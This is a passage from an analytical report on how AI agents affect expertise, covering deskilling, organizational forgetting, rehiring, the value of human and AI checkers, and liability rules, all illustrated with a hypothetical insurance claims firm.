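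Ordinary business records would not show whether people lose skill when AI does their work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use mostly show how people apply skills they already have, while experiments that measure learning are small. At the claims firm, a junior who understands every settlement and one who approves them without understanding them could produce identical logs. Executives' impressions are also weak evidence. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they were already seeing deskilling, but those leaders may have been repeating what they had read.

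### Learning the wrong lesson

To test for mis-skilling, researchers could train people with an AI that repeatedly makes the same mistake, then see whether they make that mistake when working without it. The experiments on programmers and students were not designed to do this. Liu and colleagues gave their AI the correct answers, so it was unlikely to teach anyone a false rule.

There is more evidence that people learn bad ways of checking AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs that an answer was accurate. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People come to trust these shortcuts because they save time and often work. They are especially dangerous for auditors, who may become faster and more confident while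 missing the same kind of error every time. But the studies don't show that AI caused people to forget a better method.

### Practice that keeps skill alive

Singh and colleagues list several methods firms already use to keep people in practice: periods of work without AI, a minimum number of unaided cases before someone gets access to AI, and rules that people must record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. The oil company Shell, for instance, requires early-career staff to frame a problem themselves before using AI. These rules also address a problem of self-control, since a study cited by Singh and colleagues found that learners ask for too much help even when they understand the long-term harm.

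The guarded tutor has the best support of the methods researchers have tested, because Bastani and colleagues compared it directly with an ordinary tutor. A claims firm's equivalent might be an agent that points a junior to the relevant policy clause and waits for the junior's answer before showing its own. This would slow the junior down, and the students' results suggest it would prevent harm to learning but teach no more than ordinary practice does.

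Doing some work without AI may not be enough to preserve skill. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, their doctors still did about 47 percent of the examinations in the study without it, but detection on those examinations fell. If AI caused the decline, doing nearly half the examinations unaided did not prevent it. A minimum share of unaided work protects skill in Huang and Vishnoi's model, but workers may also need feedback or some other reason to stay alert.

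The aviation studies suggest that firms should focus practice on the mental parts of a job. Mengelkoch and colleagues concluded that people need more frequent practice in cognitive skills than in well-learned physical ones, which need only occasional practice. Flying rules reflect this difference. Pilots are allowed to fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but they lose permission to fly by instruments after six months. Most of a claims expert's work is cognitive, so an annual refresher may be too little.

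The content of the practice also matters. In the 747 simulator, pilots whose airlines had given them practice with puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than pilots without it. Casner and colleagues think this may be because such training covers only a few familiar failures, but they still see simulators as a promising way to maintain cognitive skills. A claims firm could apply this by planting a different kind of error in its agents' work each time and checking whether its experts find and correct it.

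The claims firm can work out how much such practice would be worth. In a serious failure, its two experts reduce the total loss from $30 million to $14 million. Suppose that without practice they became 21 percent less effective, matching the fall in detection in Poland. This figure is only illustrative, since finding adenomas is very different from settling claims. The loss in a failure would then be about $17.4 million. With a 10 percent yearly chance of failure, the expected harm would rise by $336,000 a year, of which the firm would bear $134,000. The firm would therefore not spend $200,000 a year on practice that prevented the whole decline, even though society would gain a net $136,000 a year from it.

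## What happens to organizations that let expertise go?

Regular practice might keep the claims firm's two experts sharp, but the firm could still lose much of its ability to recover if one of them left. Suppose the firm once took over policies from another insurer that had promised some customers flood cover, even though their written policies exclude it. Nobody wrote the promise down, but one expert remembers it, and the agents honor it because they learned from past settlements. If that expert leaves and the agents then fail, the remaining expert, however skilled, will follow the written policies and wrongly deny those claims. An outside expert would make the same mistake, because nothing in the files would lead anyone to ask about a promise.

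Firms can lose routines in the same way. The departed expert may have called the fraud team every Friday about odd claims. When the calls stop, the fraud team hears of fewer odd claims and has no reason to think anything is wrong. Researchers call this organizational forgetting, and it can happen even if everyone who stays is as skilled as before. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* points out that forgetting can also be useful. For example, a firm gains little by remembering how it processed claims by fax.

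A well-known estimate of how fast organizations forget comes from aircraft production. Factories normally need fewer hours of labor per plane as they build more. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a large airliner whose labor hours per plane rose again after production slowed in the 1970s. He estimated that the company lost about 39 percent of its production experience each year. At that rate, a factory that stopped building planes would have about 23 percent of its experience left after three years.

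Estimates like this do not show whether the workers forgot or left. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) found that staff turnover at ambulance companies did twice as much damage as the decay of individual skill. If claims work were similar, a firm that paid for practice but let its experts leave would be treating the smaller problem. But the balance seems to vary between industries. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found that hiring and firing explained little of the change in productivity at American shipyards during the Second World War. Departures probably do less harm where more of the knowledge is in tools and written procedures.

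### An accounting firm replaces its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm that discovered by accident that it had lost expertise. The firm, which the paper calls AccComp, is based in Northern Europe, has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps accounts for other companies. Its accountants track how clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. Tax and accounting rules treat this loss differently, so the accountants also have to track the differences from year to year. In 2008 AccComp installed software that did almost all of this automatically.

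The tax office used to query the firm's reports regularly, but the software was so accurate that queries became rare, and the accountants lost a source of feedback. They seldom opened the function that explained the software's calculations. One stopped paying attention in training sessions because the software already contained the rules, and another answered the tax office's remaining questions by pasting in text the software suggested. Eventually they submitted the software's reports without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the figures.

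As a precaution, AccComp's managers made one accountant responsible for keeping up with changes in the rules and teaching the others. But they only encouraged the rest to attend outside courses, and they never tested what anyone knew. Stricter requirements would have looked like a waste of time as long as the reports were right, and much of the firm's knowledge ended up with one person.

In 2015 AccComp replaced the software to simplify its computer systems. The new system had no functions for this work, and the managers did not realize how much the old one had been doing. The accountant responsible for the rules disliked the decision and left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures. One accountant told the researchers that the team hadn't known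 the software did this, or that it needed to be done.

AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker, who traced the missing differences and produced correct reports. The accountants then had to relearn the work by studying old client files, trying to reconstruct the software's logic from spreadsheets, reading tax law and asking colleagues in other departments. The firm made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, roughly two years after the change.

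This is the clearest documented case of missing experts slowing a recovery, but the software was a specialized accounting program, not an AI agent, and it never broke down. The researchers relied on 25 interviews with 16 people, partly about events years earlier, and did not test anyone's skills or estimate what the disruption cost. According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial. The manager may well be right, since seven years of saved work could outweigh two difficult years.

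The shortage of similar cases is only weak evidence that they are rare, because a firm that can no longer do its own work has good reason to keep quiet about it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found their case by chance during interviews about automation in general. These failures are also hard to see from inside the firm. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that managers take plausible AI output as proof that they have replaced the underlying expertise. The paper offers no new data, but AccComp's managers made much the same mistake.

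### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. The United States made it in the 1980s and closed the production facilities in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a program to refurbish the warheads and needed to make Fogbank again. The NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

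The NNSA recognized the danger and made a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, experiment in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an easier substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late. The agency stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 because it had moved the money to other weapons, and it did less work there than planned after resuming in 2004. It dropped the substitute partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

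In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

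People disagreed about whether this was a case of lost expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blamed mismanagement, and an NNSA spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* denied that the department had lost crucial skills. GAO also concluded that better management might have avoided the delay. But the NNSA itself had recognized at the start that it lacked the knowledge to make Fogbank. Poor management delayed the relearning, which was necessary because the knowledge had been lost.

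The $69 million was small for a program that the NNSA had at various times expected to cost between $2.1 billion and $6.2 billion. The NNSA also had years of warning, but a claims firm would have to start relearning the work on the day its agents failed, with customers already waiting.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford noticed it was short of expertise while it could still hire people who had it. In June 2026 it said it had hired 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years to improve quality, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*. The group included people from Ford's suppliers as well as former employees, though some headlines called this rehiring.

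Ford has not said that it dismissed these engineers to replace them with AI. Many of its most experienced engineers had left before the company could use their knowledge, according to a BBC report cited by Quartz (2026). *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces* (Sellers, 2026) notes that Ford has over 5,000 fewer workers than in 2020. That figure covers the whole workforce, so it does not show how many engineers left or why.

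Ford does admit that it expected too much of automation. It had relied more and more on automated quality systems, and Charles Poon, a vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product by feeding its design requirements to AI. The veterans now run compulsory weekly design reviews, train younger colleagues and reprogram the AI tools. Ford has kept the tools, including a vision system with more than 1,000 cameras that checks details such as hose connections in 33 plants.

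Ford then rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's yearly survey of the first three months of new-car ownership. It was still the most recalled carmaker in America, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. Recalls often involve cars designed years earlier, so they would be slow to reflect better engineering, and nobody yet knows how well the newer cars will last.

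The engineers could be worth their cost even if they produced only part of the savings. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said lower warranty and recall costs were contributing "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars." If each engineer costs $300,000 a year, which is a guess, the whole group costs $105 million and would cover that by producing about a third of a $300 million saving. Ford has published nothing that separates the engineers' contribution from the effects of its other changes, and Farley mostly credited hard work and attention to detail across the company.

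### How often do firms rehire?

The available figures on rehiring come from companies with something to sell. Robert Half, a recruitment firm, surveyed hiring managers in the United States and Canada. Just under a third of those who had cut a role mainly because of AI later rehired for the same or a similar one, according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026). Their most common reasons included that AI needed more human oversight than expected and that they still needed staff who knew the business. The article gives no sample size. The survey counts managers instead of jobs, so a manager who cut twenty roles and refilled one counts the same as a manager who refilled all twenty.

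The consultancy Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30 percent of the workers they laid off because AI replaced them, often at a much higher cost. Tilo (2026), in *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*, reports the forecast without a sample or method. The article also cites a count of 116,175 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and August 2026. If Gartner's rate applied to these cuts, employers would need to refill about 35,000 of the jobs. The forecast does not cover whether employers will be able to find the workers they need.

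Many of the jobs firms restore are also easier to fill than the job of a retained expert. Commonwealth Bank in Australia reversed a decision to replace 45 customer-service workers with AI, and a Swedish financial technology company brought back some customer-service staff because its customers wanted human support. A bank can train a new customer-service worker much faster than an insurer can train someone to judge back injuries.

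### Can markets correct their own mistakes?

Reversals like Ford's are the best evidence for leaving firms alone. A firm that cuts too many experts suffers for it and hires some back, and its competitors can learn from the mistake without making it themselves. Some mistakes are worth making, because a firm may not find out which experts it needs until it tries to manage without them. If regulators had forbidden the cuts, firms would still be paying for the experts who turned out to be unnecessary. In Robert Half's survey, more than two-thirds of the managers who had cut roles had not refilled them.

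The same reversals also fit the less comforting explanation that firms can correct course only while they can still hire the people they let go. Ford found engineers who had spent decades designing cars. AccComp found consultants who still understood its old software. Most of the NNSA's experts had retired, and it needed years to relearn what they had known. If AI agents take over the routine work everywhere, and firms stop training juniors, a firm that changes its mind in ten years could be in the NNSA's position.

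Much depends on how soon a firm discovers its mistake. Defective cars regularly produce warranty claims, so Ford had frequent evidence of its mistake. The claims firm has a serious failure only once in ten years on average. Suppose it wrongly dismisses both of its experts. Its expected yearly cost rises from $960,000 to $1.2 million, but its accounts show a saving of $400,000 in every year without a failure. It has a 59 percent chance of going five years without one, and by then it will have saved $2 million and the cut will look like a success. When the failure comes, the firm loses $12 million instead of the $5.6 million it would have lost with two experts.

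If 15 percent of the dismissed experts retire, change careers or lose too much skill each year, 44 percent will be left after five years and 20 percent after ten. A firm that learns only from failures will therefore probably try to rehire when more than half of its former experts are no longer available. For the same reason, waiting before an irreversible cut is most valuable where failures are rare. A firm can learn sooner by switching its agents off for a day and seeing what its staff can't do, a test that AccComp ran unintentionally.

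Firms may not need their own former employees if specialists stay in practice by serving many clients, as AccComp's consultants did. This works well for knowledge that firms share, such as tax law, but less well for knowledge particular to one firm, such as an old promise about flood cover. Relying on outside specialists can also be expensive. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that a firm without its own expertise gives its software supplier more bargaining power. The supplier may also lack the expertise, since a company that sells claims agents may employ many AI engineers but few people who can settle a claim by hand.

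A firm that hires to replace lost expertise can also take experts from other firms. Every engineer Ford hired away from a supplier left that supplier with one fewer, so the 350 hires don't mean that the industry gained 350 experts. Rehiring at a higher wage increases the number of experts only if it keeps people from retiring, brings them back to the trade or persuades others to train.

News reports of firms reversing their cuts are a poor guide to how often cuts fail or how easily firms can undo them. Firms that tried to rehire and found nobody rarely announce it, so the reports make cuts look easier to reverse than they are. The reports also overstate how often cuts are mistakes, because firms whose cuts worked out have little to announce. Better evidence would come from following a large group of firms from the day they cut expert jobs and recording how many later tried to refill them,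 how long it took and what went wrong in the meantime.

Even a firm that fully corrected its mistake would rehire only as many experts as serve its own interest. If the claims firm dismissed both experts and hired them back the next morning, it would still have two fewer than the number that is best for society.

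## Do human checkers add anything, and could AI check AI instead?

In the claims firm's tables, every expert reduces the loss in a failure. A critic of retaining experts would dispute that. If experts miss most of the agents' errors, or overrule the agents when the agents are right, the firm is wasting much of the $400,000 it spends on two experts, and would waste even more by keeping four. AI could then do any worthwhile checking, at a price that falls every year.

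### Do people improve on AI's answers?

The best-known evidence against human checkers is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of them was better alone. Combining them improved performance when people were better than AI at the task and reduced it when AI was better. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were also more promising for creating content. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so the AI in them is long out of date. But if people help only where they are better than the AI, they should help less as AI improves.

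A more recent experiment supports that prediction. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether statements were true. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading AI model in 2024.

| Who decides | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
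| AI when it is confident, people alone otherwise | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident, people who see its estimate otherwise | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's estimate and had the final say on everything did slightly worse than the AI alone. They improved on it only when the AI decided the cases it was confident about. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would give people a much smaller but still substantial share of the cases and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. That estimate is based on the behavior of the original participants, who were not professional fact-checkers.

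Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science* compared doctors with MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that could ask for more information about a simulated patient, order tests and revise its diagnosis. On 304 complex cases from a medical journal, the system found the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time, while doctors scored 36 percent with reference materials and 22 percent without (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent.

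If the doctor's and the system's errors on the complex cases were unrelated, the system alone would be right in almost nine cases for every one in which the doctor alone was right. On the emergency cases, the ratio would be about 4.5 to one. A doctor with those odds has little reason to overrule the system. But Microsoft compared its system with individual doctors and left out the specialist teams that hospitals can call on. The comparison was also a simulation, so it does not show whether patients would get better care.

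People can still add something if their mistakes differ from the AI's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models did better than doctors or AI models alone, because their different kinds of mistakes partly canceled out. The models were older and weaker than those in Microsoft's study. The groups also combined separate opinions, whereas a checker usually sees the AI's answer before forming a view.

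### How checkers go wrong

Checkers who see the AI's answer first are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms after showing them suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites those figures as evidence that checking under an AI suggestion degrades judgment. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy also fell, from 82 percent when the suggestion was right to 46 percent when it was wrong. Experience makes a claims expert a better checker, but even a very good one may miss half of the errors they would have avoided working alone.

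Checkers can also trust AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues' participants gave the AI's estimates too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. At least 7.7 percent of their wrong answers came from combining the AI's estimates with their own information badly. They also put in 9 to 11 percent less effort when they could see the AI's estimate. A firm that tells its checkers to be more skeptical may therefore catch more of the agents' errors but also overturn more of their correct decisions.

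The firm may never find out which effect is larger. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (2023), Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan model a person supervising a machine that recommends, for example, whether to perform a biopsy. The person learns whether the machine was right only if the biopsy goes ahead, a problem they call verification bias.

Suppose the claims agents recommend investigating 100 claims for fraud, and an expert approves 40 investigations and rejects 60. The firm learns how often the agents were right about the 40, but not about the 60. If they were right about the 60 too, the firm pays 60 fraudulent claims and the expert's record shows none of these mistakes. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a person can overrule a better machine forever without becoming sure which of them is better, or can wrongly conclude that the machine is better. The firm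 could avoid this by investigating a random sample of the claims its expert wanted to pay.

### Paying people to stay alert

Rare errors are expensive to find, even with perfect checkers. Suppose the agents make one error in every 1,000 settlements and an expert needs three minutes to check each settlement. If the expert costs $200,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, each check costs $5 and each error costs $5,000 to find. Checking every settlement is worthwhile for society only if the average error does more than $5,000 of harm. The firm bears 40 percent of the harm, so its threshold is $12,500. If the agents made one error in every 100 settlements, finding each error would cost only $500.

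In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon identified a further cost, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer usually can't see how carefully a checker reads, so it has to reward results. But when AI is nearly always right, the results are nearly always good however carefully the checker reads.

Suppose an expert would need an extra $1 to read a settlement carefully instead of just clicking "approve," and the firm offers a bonus for every settlement that turns out to be correct. If one settlement in 1,000 contains an error, an expert who reads nothing still collects 999 bonuses. Reading all 1,000 takes $1,000 worth of effort and earns one more bonus, so the bonus has to be at least $1,000. The firm then pays $1 million in bonuses to catch one error. If one settlement in 100 contained an error, a $100 bonus would be enough, and each error caught would cost $10,000. Making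 the agents ten times as reliable therefore makes each error a hundred times as expensive to catch.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, state this more generally. If p is the AI's error rate and pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, then:

expected pay per task ≥ C / p

The constant C depends on how much effort the employer wants. More complicated rules may cost less, but Yin and colleagues prove that pay based only on accuracy still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

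For any particular error rate, the problem can be much smaller than the example suggests. Suppose the firm pays a single bonus of $1,600 if a batch of 1,000 settlements contains no errors. An expert who reads nothing has a 37 percent chance of getting it, so skipping the work saves $1,000 of effort but costs about $1,010 in expected pay. A salaried expert who could lose a good job over a missed error has a similar reason to read carefully. But if only one in ten missed errors ever comes to light, the bonus has to rise to about $10,500.

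Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the firm adds 20 wrong settlements to each 1,000 and pays $50 for each one the expert catches, an expert who catches them all earns $1,000 however rare the real errors are. The planted errors have to look like real ones, and the firm must remove any that the expert misses before they reach customers. Planted errors might also keep experts in practice, though the theory behind this still needs testing. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) argues that people sensibly copy an assistant that has always been right, check more once they have seen it make mistakes, and learn as much from a genuine check whatever prompted it.

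Making errors predictable reduces the $5,000 of working time it takes experts to find one, while motivating the experts does not. If all the errors fall among 50 settlements in every 1,000 that experts can recognize as risky, finding one costs $250. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. It also warns that a firm facing the paradox may delay adopting better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or drop human checks and accept occasional failures. Dropping human checks is the right choice if the errors are scattered at random and each does only $1,000 of harm.

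### The price of an AI check

AI does not need a bonus to stay alert, and it is getting cheaper quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for instance, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years.

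Suppose an AI check of a settlement costs $1 today and an expert's check stays at $5.

| | Expert's check | AI check, price falling 13-fold a year | AI check, price falling 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $5 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| In one year | $5 | $0.08 | $0.21 |
| In two years | $5 | $0.006 | $0.05 |

If experts also recheck 2 percent of the settlements, they add 10 cents to the average cost of checking a settlement. That is a small part of the total today, but in two years, at the faster rate, it would be about 94 percent, and firms would be tempted to cut the expert rechecks.

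The fall in price applies to a fixed level of performance, so a firm that needs the newest model to catch the newest agents' errors may keep paying about $1. Roodman and Bye also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Even so, price is unlikely to stop firms from using AI checkers. Catalini, Hui and Wu raise the bigger worry that these checkers share the agents' blind spots.

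### When checkers share a blind spot

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of errors get past both of them. If they have exactly the same blind spots, 10 percent do, and the firm gains nothing from using both. In general, if ρ is the correlation between their misses:

share of errors that both miss = 0.01 + 0.09 × ρ

AI models' errors seem to be highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models. At the average of 0.77, combining three equally good forecasters reduces random error only as much as combining 1.2 independent ones would. Some of the correlation comes from the events themselves, because a result that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction. The paper gives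 a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research, whose questions may have been easier or harder to predict.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. It also found that two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

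In these studies, every model got the same question and information, which is the hardest situation for a checker. For example, an AI checking a windshield claim could read the garage's invoice when the agent that settled it had seen only the customer's description. Giving the checker different evidence, or a test to run, probably helps more than buying it from a different supplier.

Disagreement between models is useful even when a vote among them is not. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. If an expert correctly settled every question on which the models disagreed, at most 1.6 percent of the answers would be wrong, compared with 9.5 percent for the best model alone. But with 15 models, the expert might have to settle a great many disagreements.

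A person can be a more useful second checker than another AI, even if the person is less accurate. Suppose a firm's AI checker misses 10 percent of errors. If the firm adds a second AI that also misses 10 percent, and the two AIs' misses have a correlation of 0.77, 7.9 percent of errors get past both checkers. If it instead adds a person who misses 30 percent, but whose misses have a correlation of only 0.2 with the first AI's, 5.7 percent get past both. This advantage may disappear if the person sees the AI's verdict first, because automation bias makes people more likely to miss the same errors as the AI.

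But a person costs far more than an additional AI checker. In a million settlements with 1,000 errors, the original AI checker misses 100. A person would catch about 43 of those for $5 million, or roughly $118,000 per error caught. The additional AI would catch only 21, but at $1 a check, each would cost about $48,000 to catch, and less than $4,000 after a 13-fold fall in price. Different blind spots are therefore a good reason to have people check some of the agents' work, but not all of it.

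### Proofs that a computer can check

For some software, a firm can replace checkers' opinions with mathematical proof. In formal verification, someone states a property precisely, such as "this program never pays more than the policy limit," and a person or an AI writes a proof that it holds for every permitted input. A small, trusted program then checks the proof and rejects any step that does not follow. This check works even if the AI that wrote the proof shares a blind spot with the AI that wrote the code.

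Such proofs used to take people years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If AI writes the proofs, they become practical for much more software. An engineer who trusts the proof checker then doesn't have to search the code for faults the proof rules out, so people have much less to inspect.

Somebody still has to choose the right property to prove. A proof that a program can never crash with a memory error does not establish that the program computes the right answer. A claims firm could prove that its software applies a flood exclusion exactly as written, and the software would still wrongly deny customers whom another insurer had promised flood cover. AI can help draft the property, but a person who knows the business has to confirm that it is what the firm wants. For a back-injury claim, nobody can define a correct settlement precisely enough to prove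 that the software reached one.

### Where people keep their value

Rereading every result is the weakest use of a retained expert, especially where AI is more accurate than the expert and errors are rare, scattered and inexpensive. Looking for systematic faults is a much better use. Suppose the agents and their AI checkers misread the same policy clause, which affects 2 percent of claims. The AI checkers will pass every affected settlement, however many they examine. An expert who reviews a random sample of 150 settlements has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one that is affected.

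An expert could avoid automation bias by working out each of the 150 settlements before looking at the agents' answer. At 15 minutes each, this would take one person a full week and cost about $3,750, so doing it every week would take up all of one expert's time. The savings would cover the cost of the claims firm's third expert if such audits cut the yearly chance of a serious failure from 10 to 9 percent. The audits would be a waste if the agents made only isolated mistakes, because at one error in 1,000 an expert would find roughly one every seven weeks.

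Accuracy statistics are a poor measure of how useful experts are for recovery. An expert who settles claims less well than the agents is still useful when the agents can't settle any. The strongest challenge to keeping experts for recovery is a backup agent based on a different model. Suppose the claims firm gets one for free and it takes over successfully in six failures out of ten. The yearly chance that the firm needs people then falls from 10 to 4 percent, and since one expert would save it only $160,000, the firm keeps none. The best number for society falls from four to two. Backup AI therefore makes human recovery capacity less valuable, but it does not remove the gap between the firm's best number and society's. If the backup fails along with the main agents in more than four failures out of ten, the firm and society both need more people.

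Another reason to keep a person is to have someone responsible for the agents' settlements, which is easy to confuse with checking them. A person can take responsibility for settlements without rereading any of them, but won't catch errors that way. Some decisions do need a person with authority. When a policy clause is ambiguous, the firm has to decide whether to read it in the policyholder's favor, and better predictions can't determine what it owes its customers. A few people can make these decisions for a very large number of claims, because the amount of work depends on the number of disputed clauses, not the number of settlements.

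## Can liability make firms pay for enough oversight?

The claims firm keeps two experts instead of four because it bears only 40 percent of the harm when its agents fail. The obvious remedy is to make it pay for the rest. Tort law, which determines when people can recover losses from whoever harmed them, has two main rules. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm its agents cause, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. To compare the rules, we ignore lost customers and assume that a failure costs the firm only what a court orders it to pay.

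### Strict liability and negligence

Either rule can lead the firm to keep four experts. Under strict liability, the firm's yearly cost equals society's, which is lowest, at $1.55 million, with four experts. Under negligence, suppose the court considers four experts reasonable. With four, the firm owes nothing after a failure and pays only $800,000 a year in salaries. With three, it would be liable for the $10 million loss from a failure, and its yearly cost would be $1.6 million. Shavell (2005) shows more generally in *Liability for Accidents* that both rules produce the best level of care, provided that injurers can pay and courts set the right standard.

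Setting the right standard is difficult. Under strict liability, a court has to measure only the harm. Under negligence, it also has to work out how much care the firm took and how much would have been best. American courts often rely on a formula from a 1947 decision by Judge Learned Hand, which Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies to people who oversee AI. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the loss, L:

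B < P × L

For the claims firm, each expert is a separate precaution, and L is the loss that one more expert would prevent. The fourth expert costs $200,000 a year and prevents $2.5 million of loss in a failure, or $250,000 in an average year, so a firm that doesn't hire a fourth is negligent. A fifth would prevent only $150,000 in an average year, so the firm isn't negligent if it doesn't hire one. To decide this, the court needs to know the failure rate and the loss at every staffing level, which the firm itself hardly knows. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could provide these figures. They may be useful for common errors, but they are a doubtful guide to a failure that happens once in ten years.

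Mistakes by the court change what the firm does. If the court thinks three experts are enough, the firm keeps three. If it demands seven, the firm hires seven, because $1.4 million in salaries is less than the $1.55 million it would cost to keep four and pay for failures. If the court demands eight, the firm ignores the standard and keeps four. Uncertainty about the standard tends to make firms too careful. Suppose a firm has four experts and could rule out a negligence finding by hiring a fifth. It will hire the fifth if it thinks the chance of being found negligent with four is above about 27 percent.

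A negligence rule also can't account for care that a court can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. A court can count a firm's experts and read their training records, but it can't easily find out how closely they read each settlement. This matters less under strict liability, because the firm pays for every error the experts miss and so has its own reason to keep them attentive.

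Strict liability and negligence differ most in how widely they lead firms to use agents. Even with four experts, the claims firm's agents cause $750,000 of expected harm a year. A careful firm pays for that harm under strict liability but not under negligence. Suppose the agents save the firm $1.2 million a year, before counting experts and failures. Under negligence, the firm uses them and gains $400,000, while society loses $350,000. Under strict liability, it would not use them. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate rule if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties. In this example, negligence leads the firm to employ the right number of experts, but also to use agents whose total costs to society exceed their savings.

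Negligence is nevertheless the usual rule. Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues against the requirement that they be uncommon in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. The requirement is odd for AI agents because, as more insurers adopt them, the total harm the agents can do increases but their use becomes less likely to qualify for strict liability.

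### When the firm cannot pay

Neither rule can make a firm pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a party treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to them. Suppose the claims firm has only $12 million in assets. The table compares its yearly costs with those of a firm that can pay for any failure.

| Experts kept | Strict liability, firm can pay in full | Strict liability, $12m in assets | Negligence with four experts required, $12m in assets |
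|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00m | $1.20m | $1.20m |
| 1 | $2.20m | $1.40m | $1.40m |
| 2 | $1.80m | $1.60m | $1.60m |
| 3 | $1.60m | $1.60m | $1.60m |
| 4 | $1.55m | $1.55m | $0.80m |
| 5 | $1.60m | $1.60m | $1.00m |

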